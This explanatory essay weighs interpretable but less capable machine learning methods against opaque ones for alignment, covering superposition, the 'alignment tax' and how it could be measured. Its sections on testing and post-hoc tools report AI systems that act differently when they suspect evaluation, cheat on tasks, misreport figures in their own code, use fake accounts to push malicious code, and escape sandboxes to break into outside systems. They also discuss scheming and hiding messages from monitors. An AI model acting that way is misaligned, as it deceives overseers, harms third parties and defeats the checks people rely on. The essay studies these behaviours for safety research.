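# Choosing less efficient but more interpretable machine learning methods for the sake of alignment

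## What is traded, and where the idea came from

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. The methods behind the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce software that nobody, including its makers, can fully explain. A developer can instead choose a method that produces software people can understand, though that software is less capable or costs more to run. Some AI safety researchers favour this choice for the sake of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. If people can see how a system reaches its outputs, they have a chance to notice that it is pursuing the wrong aim before it does damage.

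The developer gains interpretability, the degree to which people can correctly work out how a system produces its outputs. In exchange, the developer may have to accept lower accuracy or use more computing power, money or time.

### How training produces something nobody can read

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after a further step such as setting negative values to zero. The weights start out random, so the output is nonsense until training corrects them. In training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction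 that lowers it. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever comes next. After enough repetitions the error is small, and the network with its final weights is the finished system.

Developers design the training procedure, but according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone who has the model file can print every weight, but there are billions of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks as tangles in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to perform several functions. Training only reduces error, so it does not favor arrangements that a person could understand.

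A neural network would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier with one neuron for the colour red and another for a left-facing curve. In real networks, a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The paper uses small models to test an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions.

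Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 when present, and the second subtracts 1. A rule that reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second is right except when both are present, because they then cancel to zero and both look absent. If each feature appears independently with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*². When *p* is one in a hundred, sharing fails on one input in ten thousand, while using the number for the first feature and ignoring the second fails on one in a hundred. Counting each misread feature as one error, sharing averages 2*p*² errors per input and ignoring the second feature averages *p*, so sharing makes fewer errors whenever *p* is below one half.

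The same example shows why the result is hard to interpret. The rule above works only because it treats positive and negative values separately. A linear readout is the simplest kind of probe, but even the best one recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A poor score from such a probe therefore does not mean that the feature is missing.

This crowding also seems to be part of why large networks perform well. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) built small models and varied the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. Models with little superposition stored the most common features cleanly and dropped the rest. Models with strong superposition stored all the features with overlaps, and their error was lower and fell in inverse proportion to their width, over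 a wide range of assumptions about how common each feature was. Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, which must fit more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) into a few thousand dimensions at most, and found strong superposition in them too. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis treats each token as a feature and covers only the output end of the network, so the layers in between are still unmeasured.

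*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, suggests that an ordinary network resembles a compressed version of a larger, sparser one in which each neuron stands for a single concept. On this view, making a network readable means decompressing it, and the loss in efficiency comes from the larger network's size.

The loss of efficiency depends on how it is measured. Elhage and colleagues noted that if only active neurons require computation, dedicated neurons could replace a shared one without adding any arithmetic. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on symbolic logic tasks in which researchers split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Each neuron then mixed fewer features, and the network became more accurate. So making a network more interpretable does not always make it less efficient, at least on small problems.

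Superposition also doesn't explain every neuron that responds to more than one concept. Two concepts can lie along perpendicular directions that are at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both concepts even though their directions don't overlap, and a change of coordinates gives each concept its own axis. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotated directions.

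### What people mean by "interpretable"

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The system has no data on applicants' race, but the approval rate for black applicants keeps dropping. In a trial with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. An auditor has to find out why, and at least three different things could count as an answer.

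One kind of interpretability is a readable mechanism, where the auditor follows the computation that turned an application into a refusal and finds the quantity that led to the refusal. Another is readable reasoning, where the system writes out its assessment before giving a verdict and the auditor reads the text. OpenAI distinguishes sharply between the two. It says the written reasoning of current models is already useful and seems to be informative about behaviour such as deception, but it calls relying on that reasoning entirely "brittle". It says reverse-engineering the mechanism has been less useful so far but could in principle explain more, with fewer assumptions.

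The third sense is whether people understand what the training process rewarded. Suppose the bank trained its system only to predict who repays. Training would then have rewarded any method that predicted well, including one that used an address as a stand-in for race. If experienced loan officers had instead graded each step of the assessment, the bank would know what kind of work it had encouraged, though it still could not see how the finished network does that work. A system can be interpretable in one of these senses and opaque in the other two, and people who argue about "interpretable AI" do not always say which they mean.

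A second distinction is between post-hoc explanation and methods that are interpretable by design. Post-hoc explanation uses separate tools to explain a finished model. In a method that is interpretable by design, the explanation is part of the computation. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose a test for telling them apart. The parts that people are supposed to read must lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them directly changes the answer. This is a good test of whether the readable part matters, but it doesn't show whether the part's label is accurate, since an ordinary, unreadable neuron also lies on that path. Some hybrid methods add a side channel for information that the readable part would lose. Gao and colleagues count these as interpretable by design and accept that the explanation then covers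 less of what the model does.

Post-hoc tools don't affect the model's performance, but their descriptions of the model may not match it. A popular example, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that approximates the first network's internal numbers as combinations of a few features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the tool has found something the model uses.

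Methods that are interpretable by design avoid that gap but have other drawbacks. Gao and colleagues say that performance and interpretability no longer have to be mutually exclusive. Yet they list a drawback for each of the five design principles in their survey, from less efficient training to a loss of expressive power.

### From inspectable methods to an "alignment tax"

Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared methods using the example of a bank whose mortgage system rejects black applicants. If the system is a complicated neural network, they wrote, it may prove nearly impossible to find out why. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, and a Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by probabilities. Programmers can inspect either one, so an auditor might discover that the system relies on the addresses of applicants who were born or had lived in poor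 areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that developers should want algorithms that are transparent as well as powerful, but they did not say how much power to give up for transparency.

The chapter also bears more directly on alignment where it discusses Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its programmers could not predict its individual moves, but they could trust that the moves would tend to lead towards winning positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that the safety of a general AI would have to rest on similar knowledge. Nobody can check its behaviour in every situation it will meet, so people must verify what it is trying to do. The two suggested that inspecting its design might make that possible.

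In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser turned the preference into an explicit trade in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, which quoted the chapter before its publication. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser described a tension between capability and transparency, and argued that reliability should come first in safety-critical systems. He cited Nusser (2009), who wrote that neural networks predict well but are hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well. He also cited a graph by Schultz and Cronin (2003) that compared a handful of methods on transparency and "robustness", by which they meant usefulness across many problems and data sets. The most robust methods tended to be the least transparent. Muehlhauser admitted that the sample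 was tiny but said that the trend holds more broadly. The graph is thin support for a general rule, and it doesn't show how much capability is lost for a given gain in transparency.

The case for reliability is stronger. Nusser argued that a wrong decision in a safety-related system often cannot be undone, and that no amount of good test results proves the system will perform well on all possible inputs. A transparent system allows further checks, up to formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification. A commenter on the post *Transparency in safety-critical systems* gave an example from ordinary programming. The sorting method quicksort will probably look fast every time if it is tested on a thousand long random lists, but someone who studies the code can still construct a rare list on which it is extremely slow.

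Others in the discussion were unconvinced. One argued that transparency stops helping once a system is complex enough, however clearly its designers built it, and proposed layered designs with verification inside each layer. Someone replied that such checks require transparent access to the layers. Another participant thought that source code misleads reviewers, because names and comments lead them to assume what each part is for. Muehlhauser himself had raised the problem of size. He suggested that a logical system of 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but left open which would be more transparent at 100,000. He also remarked that a Bayesian network may be no clearer than a large neural network if its hundreds of nodes match no human concept. His worry about size still applies, since a decision tree with a billion branches would not help the bank's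 auditor much.

Muehlhauser suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for opening up opaque ones. The loss that such a choice can involve was later named the "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky, and EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky whose title includes the claim that aligning an advanced AI "adds significant development time". In the talk, Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and he used "tax" for what he loses by insisting on the first.

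The alignment tax is only partly money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, extra computation and lost performance, a total that the alignment researcher Jan Leike later split into three taxes. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, aligning the system removes all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for what a model loses when its designers force its internal representations to match human concepts.

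Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. People can pay it, which may take persuasion, or coordination among groups that would otherwise undercut each other. Or they can reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms more alignable. Interpretable methods can involve both. A lab that deploys a readable but weaker model pays the tax, and researchers who find a way to train that model with half the computation reduce it for the next lab. In either case, interpretability only gives people a chance to check the model. A misaligned model with a perfectly legible mechanism stays misaligned until someone reads it and acts.

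Developers can create that chance in several ways. They can replace the network with a model or program short enough for a person to read. They can keep the network but force most of its weights to zero, so that each neuron has few connections to trace. They can make a language model compute its answer from named concepts, such as "mentions a refund". They can keep the model's reasoning in written text and avoid designs that move it into numbers nobody can read. Or they can reward the model during training for steps that people can check, as well as for the final result.

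## The argument for accepting a weaker model

A developer that gives up capability for interpretability needs some reason to expect a safer system in return. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Good behaviour in tests does not show that a model will behave well where testing is impossible, least of all if the model can tell that people are testing it.
2. Post-hoc tools explain an opaque model only partly, so they cannot fill the gap that testing leaves.
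3. Some training methods produce models that people can understand better.
4. The extra understanding reduces risk by more than the lost capability costs.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should accept the weaker model, but the evidence for them is very uneven. Researchers have collected a good deal of data on tests and post-hoc tools, and very little on whether the gain in interpretability is worth the loss in performance.

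### What a passed test is worth

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A capable enough AI will eventually have an opportunity to do something catastrophic, and developers cannot safely test it by giving it a real one. Instead, they test it on safe inputs and infer how it will act on dangerous ones. If they infer wrongly, they may not get a second attempt.

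Carlsmith doesn't think this alone makes the problem very hard. He is confident, for example, that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Such an inference is much less reliable if the subject may be trying to mislead the tester. Carlsmith's main worry is "scheming", where an AI behaves well in tests as part of a plan to gain power later. A competent schemer would act in tests just as a well-meaning model would. If both are certain to pass a given test, passing it, or any number of similar tests, is no evidence of which kind of model is being tested.

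A model has to recognise tests to adjust its behaviour to them, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it then acted differently.

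Anthropic's own audits come a little closer to measuring behaviour. An investigator used interpretability tools to read the model's internal state in each transcript, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

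In a small experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment tested one line in one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but the results are what we would expect if models do well on tests partly because they know they are being tested.

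Developers who see a new model behave better than an old one can credit either better training or the model's awareness that it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better when tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

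A model's suspicion that it is being tested does little to excuse bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Passing a test, however, becomes weaker evidence of alignment as models get better at recognising tests.

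Testing still has value. Carlsmith is optimistic about what he calls behavioural science, in which researchers can run an AI on enormous numbers of safe inputs at computer speed, isolate what triggers a bad response, and track how the pattern changes during training. He thinks people could end up with better behavioural evidence about an AI of roughly human ability than about any human they trust. Anthropic already relies on such evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of the company's alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

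### Whether post-hoc tools can fill the gap

The easiest way to find out what tests miss is to inspect the model with post-hoc tools. The case for a weaker model depends on that inspection being inadequate.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but demand for partial accounts had grown, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down and because somebody has to work out why Claude and other systems attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

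Lindsey reports more success with translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One tool of this kind is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It trains two copies of the model under study, one to turn the model's internal numbers into text and the other to recover the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the text has to carry information about what the numbers represent. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without stating this in its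 output. Because training does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues described the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length.

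An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 fits that description. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked from the agents' own message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their written reasoning. James Henry notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that the word "interpretability" does not appear in METR's 91-page report. But the investigators could not query the main model involved, so their failure to look inside it was partly due to a lack of access, which a more readable model would not have fixed.

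Both teams changed course, which supports the claim that post-hoc explanation is incomplete. But neither concluded that developers should train weaker models. They chose better partial tools for the strongest models they had, betting that post-hoc methods will be enough.

Recent work gives this argument some support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested a language model's ordinary neurons as safety tools, with no extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

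Supporters of the weaker model can reply that many of these successes involve problems that researchers planted. An auditor who finds a planted backdoor (a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off) learns that the tool can find that backdoor, but not how many others it would miss. That objection holds for now, but the tools improved a good deal during 2026, and a developer who accepts a less capable model today in order to understand it may find that next year's tools provide the same understanding without that sacrifice.

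### Three routes to a more transparent system

Even if post-hoc tools fall short, a weaker model is an improvement only if its training method makes it easier to understand. Carlsmith sorts the ways of making AI more transparent into three groups and has worries about all of them.

An "open agency" is a readable system built from opaque parts. Today's main example is an AI agent that writes out its reasoning. Carlsmith compares such a system to a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but an outsider can follow what the corporation is doing if staff must write down their plans and reasons and those memos actually drive decisions. He worries first that open agency may not be feasible, because the written reasoning may not match the real reasoning and a superintelligent system may be unable to think mainly in concepts that people can read. The opaque parts might also work against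 their overseers, for instance by hiding messages to each other in innocent-looking text. Developers can paraphrase the text to destroy such messages, or use parts too limited to scheme. Carlsmith also worries about competitiveness, because he expects that a developer could reach the same capability faster and more cheaply by letting the parts share a memory nobody can read, and that open agency will eventually carry a significant "tax".

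Carlsmith uses "interpretability" to mean making the network itself less opaque. One practical worry is that researchers seem very far from an account thorough enough to show that they have missed nothing important. He has some hope of progress because people can check interpretability results relatively easily, which makes the work suitable for large numbers of AI researchers. The deeper worry is that a full explanation may not exist in a form people can use. A superhuman system may rely on concepts no human can grasp, and some of what a network computes may have no description much shorter than the network.

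The last route is a "new paradigm" that abandons machine learning. Programmers who write a system by hand understand its mechanism, so they don't need to reverse-engineer it. One objection is that no alternative is nearly as powerful as machine learning. Carlsmith replies that the switch could wait until people are about to build superintelligence, and that AI researchers might have found the new paradigm by then. He still considers this route by far the most speculative and thinks it gives developers little guidance about what to build now.

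At small scale, training methods clearly differ in how understandable their models are. A linear regression has one coefficient per input, and OpenAI's sparse networks are easier to trace than ordinary ones. Both are far less capable than the models in AISI's tests. A developer of leading models needs the difference to persist at that level of capability, and most of Carlsmith's worries are reasons to fear that it won't.

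### Olah's doubts about the trade-off

The argument so far has assumed a trade-off between understanding and capability. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability work in 2019, doubted that the trade-off was simple. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) describes Olah's views at the time, as Hubinger interpreted them from long conversations with him.

Olah often drew a curve of models' interpretability against their capability. The curve starts high, with very simple models such as linear regression. It then drops, because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. With more capacity the concepts become crisper, and the curve rises again. Olah's example was the image classifier InceptionV1, which was more advanced than the older AlexNet and also easier to interpret. He expected the curve to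 keep rising until around human level, then fall as models developed concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien. Hubinger thought this last decline might disappear if the person interpreting the model had AI help.

If Olah was right, a developer who switches from a strong model to a moderately weaker one may lose both capability and interpretability. Switching would make sense only if the weaker model were simple enough to understand directly, or if the developer changed the method as well as the size.

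In 2019 the curve was a conjecture based on a handful of networks. Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's collaborators, has since gathered much more evidence on how readable networks are in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural changes that engineers had devised to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99% to 100% were in the new one, which had the same model size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The small ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a large network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. These results support Olah's general point better than they support his curve, because legibility depended far more on ordinary engineering than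 on size.

Cammarata also disputes that superposition explains why neurons in these early networks seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function (he counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately), another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one function. Labeling every neuron would also fall well short of explaining what the neurons do together, which is where an aim or a plan would have to be. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, developers have been making models more readable as a by-product of making them better.

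Olah also hoped that understanding models would help researchers build better ones. Researchers in 2019 mostly tried techniques and kept whatever scored well on benchmarks. With good interpretability tools, they could practise what he called deliberate design, building a system with knowledge of why it works and how it might fail. Hubinger relays Olah's analogy that people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise why a bigger one could be dangerous. Once they have seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when nobody has done it. Deliberate design would probably also speed up AI progress in general, but Olah accepted this because he expected the benefit to alignment to outweigh the harm.

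One of Olah's proposals involves an enormous loss of capability. Most developers want agents, systems that act in the world. Olah suggested training a network only to predict data, then examining what it had learned and leaving the acting to people. He called this "microscope AI". A microscope version of Google Translate would give users the knowledge of language stored inside it instead of translations. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Hubinger thought they might last for a while if the leading group of developers had a strong lead over its rivals and very good interpretability tools. Researchers lack those tools, so microscope AI depends on progress in interpretability and cannot replace it.

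### Whether the understanding repays the lost capability

A little algebra shows what the fourth premise requires. Let *m* be the probability that a model is dangerously misaligned in a way that tests miss, *d* the probability that inspection reveals it, and *a* the probability that somebody then acts in time. The remaining risk is *m*(1 − *da*). Suppose an interpretable method raises *d* from *d*₀ to *d*₁ and leaves the rest alone. With *H* for the harm and *C* for the value of the lost capability, the trade pays when

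*m* × *a* × (*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 2%, *a* is one half, and *d* rises from 30% to 70%. The risk then falls from 1.7% to 1.3%. This reduction matters a great deal if the harm is a catastrophe, but hardly at all if the model only drafts letters. The reduction shrinks if better post-hoc tools raise *d*₀, and it disappears if nobody acts on what inspection finds, because *a* is then zero.

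The most damaging objection, which concerns *d*, is that inspection may work worst on the models that matter most. Neel Nanda made this case in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He is optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). He does not expect any current line of research to yield highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Olah made a similar concession in 2019. He thought that checking a model before deployment would give developers a second chance, provided the model was not actively deceiving their tools.

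Defenders can answer that an unreliable detector is still worth having. Nanda himself thinks that help with the systems that come before superintelligence would justify the investment. Henry adds that a model can defeat testing by behaving differently when watched, but that this would not obviously defeat an inspection of its internals. Defenders can also hope that an inspection that finds nothing wrong would be more informative if the model were interpretable by design, because less of it might go unexamined. But developers who train a model to look good on inspection may teach it to fool them, as Olah and his co-authors warned when they suggested giving a model feedback on how it reaches its decisions.

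The other serious objection is that a weaker model may be less reliable. It makes more mistakes, and on Olah's account this may be because its concepts are confused. A stronger model can also behave better. On the wider benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, while the next-best and weaker model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%.

But the same experiment shows a possible problem with the comparison. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A weak model's blunders tend to show up in testing, where developers can correct them, but a strong model's failures may look like honest work. Failures of theAI that are hard to spot justify accepting a less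 efficient model that is easier to interpret. Developers therefore have to judge which kind of failure would do more harm in the intended use, and for routine customer service it is probably the blunders.

The summary of *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), an article on accountability in the legal magazine *Lawfare*, states that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Carlsmith's position, which weighs one against the other, is easier to defend. He thinks the tax on open agency might be worth accepting at least sometimes, and he points out that a developer can benefit without replacing its best model. Occasional work from a very expensive AI that people can trust, for instance on alignment research, could be extremely useful even if that AI could never compete in the market. The lost capability then matters only on the tasks the trusted system does.

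### What a buyer should demand of an explanation

In the earlier example of a bank choosing a system to assess mortgage applications, suppose a seller offers an "interpretable" model that predicts repayment slightly less accurately than an opaque one. The bank cannot estimate every term in the inequality, but it can check whether the explanations are good enough to justify even a small loss of accuracy.

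The bank should first demand that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe the computation that produced the decision. Suppose the seller's display gives low income as the reason for a refusal and shows that the applicant's address played no part. The bank's auditor can raise only the internal quantity that supposedly represents income and see whether the decision changes as it should if the explanation is right. The auditor should then repeat the test with the quantity for address. Carlsmith suggests a similar check for written reasoning, in which the text is edited to see whether the behaviour changes in the right way. A plausible explanation that fails this check is worse than none, because people will rely on it.

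The explanations should also cover most of the model's behaviour, because a seller can always find a few decisions with tidy explanations. The auditor should ask on what share of applications the model still reaches the same decision when it runs on its explained parts alone. If that share is 95%, the auditor should look hardest at the other 5%, since the unfair refusals could all be there. Explaining the whole model also raises Muehlhauser's worry about size again. Olah believed that people could in principle translate an entire neural network into faithful, understandable code, but he thought the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

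Finally, the explanations should predict failures that nobody has yet seen, since almost anyone can explain a failure afterwards. Olah's team at OpenAI used an "auditing game" to prevent such hindsight. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example to make it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The bank could hire someone to plant a fault in the same way. Naturally occurring faults are a harder and more useful test. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a low score on a hacking quiz would not have revealed.

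The seller of the mortgage system should use only the model's workings to predict a kind of creditworthy applicant that the model will wrongly refuse. The bank can then write a few hundred such applications and submit them.

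## Measuring the penalty

A seller might tell the bank that its interpretable mortgage model is "slightly less accurate", but the bank cannot compare that with other kinds of penalty. One interpretable method might score two points lower on a benchmark, while another needs ten times the computation or an extra year of development. To choose between them, a developer has to express these penalties in a common unit.

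### Leike's three taxes

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes three kinds of things a developer gives up to align a system. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is effort and expense, such as researchers' time and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned well enough to release.

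Leike's examples come mostly from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that developing it cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but OpenAI could later align a new model in about three by reusing data and infrastructure. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some translation and question-answering benchmarks, though a change to the training recovered most of the loss. A performance tax can also be negative. In one evaluation, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

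Benchmark points are hard to convert into money, so Leike suggests measuring the performance tax in inference compute, the computation a model uses each time it answers. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to regain the lost performance, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is "best-of-n", in which the model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%.

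In Leike's other example, the model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%, but this counts the answer the model would have written anyway. Ten tasks take 9 + 4 = 13 answers instead of 10, so the tax is 30%. This assumes all tasks need equal computation. If the tasks that need four tries each use ten times as much computation as the others because they are longer, the computation for ten tasks rises from 19 units to 49, and the tax is 158%.

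The measure also assumes that extra tries help. Suppose an ordinary model solves 75% of a set of problems and an interpretable one solves 50%. If the interpretable model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, its tries are independent and the scorer always recognises a correct answer, then two tries bring it to 75% and the tax is 100%. But if it always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, more tries will not close the gap. Its average score is 50% in both cases, so the developer has to run the repeated tries to measure the tax.

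### Performance, cost and date

Many interpretable methods also make training more expensive, which a measure of inference compute does not include. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares an AI system with its rivals more broadly. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon.

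Whether build time, performance or cost matters most depends on the situation. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI to pass some threshold improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project loses that race if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, AI gradually takes over the economy across several decades. A delay of 100 days then hardly matters, and the most popular systems have the best combination of performance and cost.

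A lab can often choose which kind of competitiveness to sacrifice. Suppose an interpretable method needs ten times the training computation to match an ordinary model. The lab can pay for the extra computation, release a weaker model trained on the original budget, or wait for better algorithms to make up the difference. Comparing these options requires converting performance into computation and computation into time.

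### From a gap in loss to a factor of compute

An interpretable method's compute penalty is the factor by which computation must rise for the method to match an ordinary one's performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used a similar measure, holding performance fixed and counting the computation needed to reach it. It found that the computation needed to match the 2012 image classifier AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 over the next seven years.

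For language models, researchers usually hold pretraining loss fixed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how this loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it after the first three words. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one quarter gives 1.39. Averaging over all the tokens in a test set gives the model's loss in nats per token. If one model's loss is 0.03 nats higher than another's, it typically gives the correct token about 3% less probability.

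That sounds trivial, but it may be expensive to fix. Loss tends to fall with training computation *C* along a curve known as a scaling law:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *aC*^(−*b*).

Here *L*∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computation removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the excess loss. The constant *a* sets its size, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly it shrinks as computation increases. With *b* = 0.10, using ten times the computation removes only about a fifth of the excess.

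Suppose an ordinary model has an excess loss of 0.60 nats, and an interpretable model with the same training computation has 0.63. To catch up, the interpretable model must divide its excess by 0.63/0.60 = 1.05. If both methods have the same *L*∞ and *b*, multiplying the computation by *k* divides the excess by *k*^*b*. The compute penalty is therefore

*k* = 1.05^(1/*b*),

which is about 1.6 if *b* is 0.10 and about 2.7 if *b* is 0.05.

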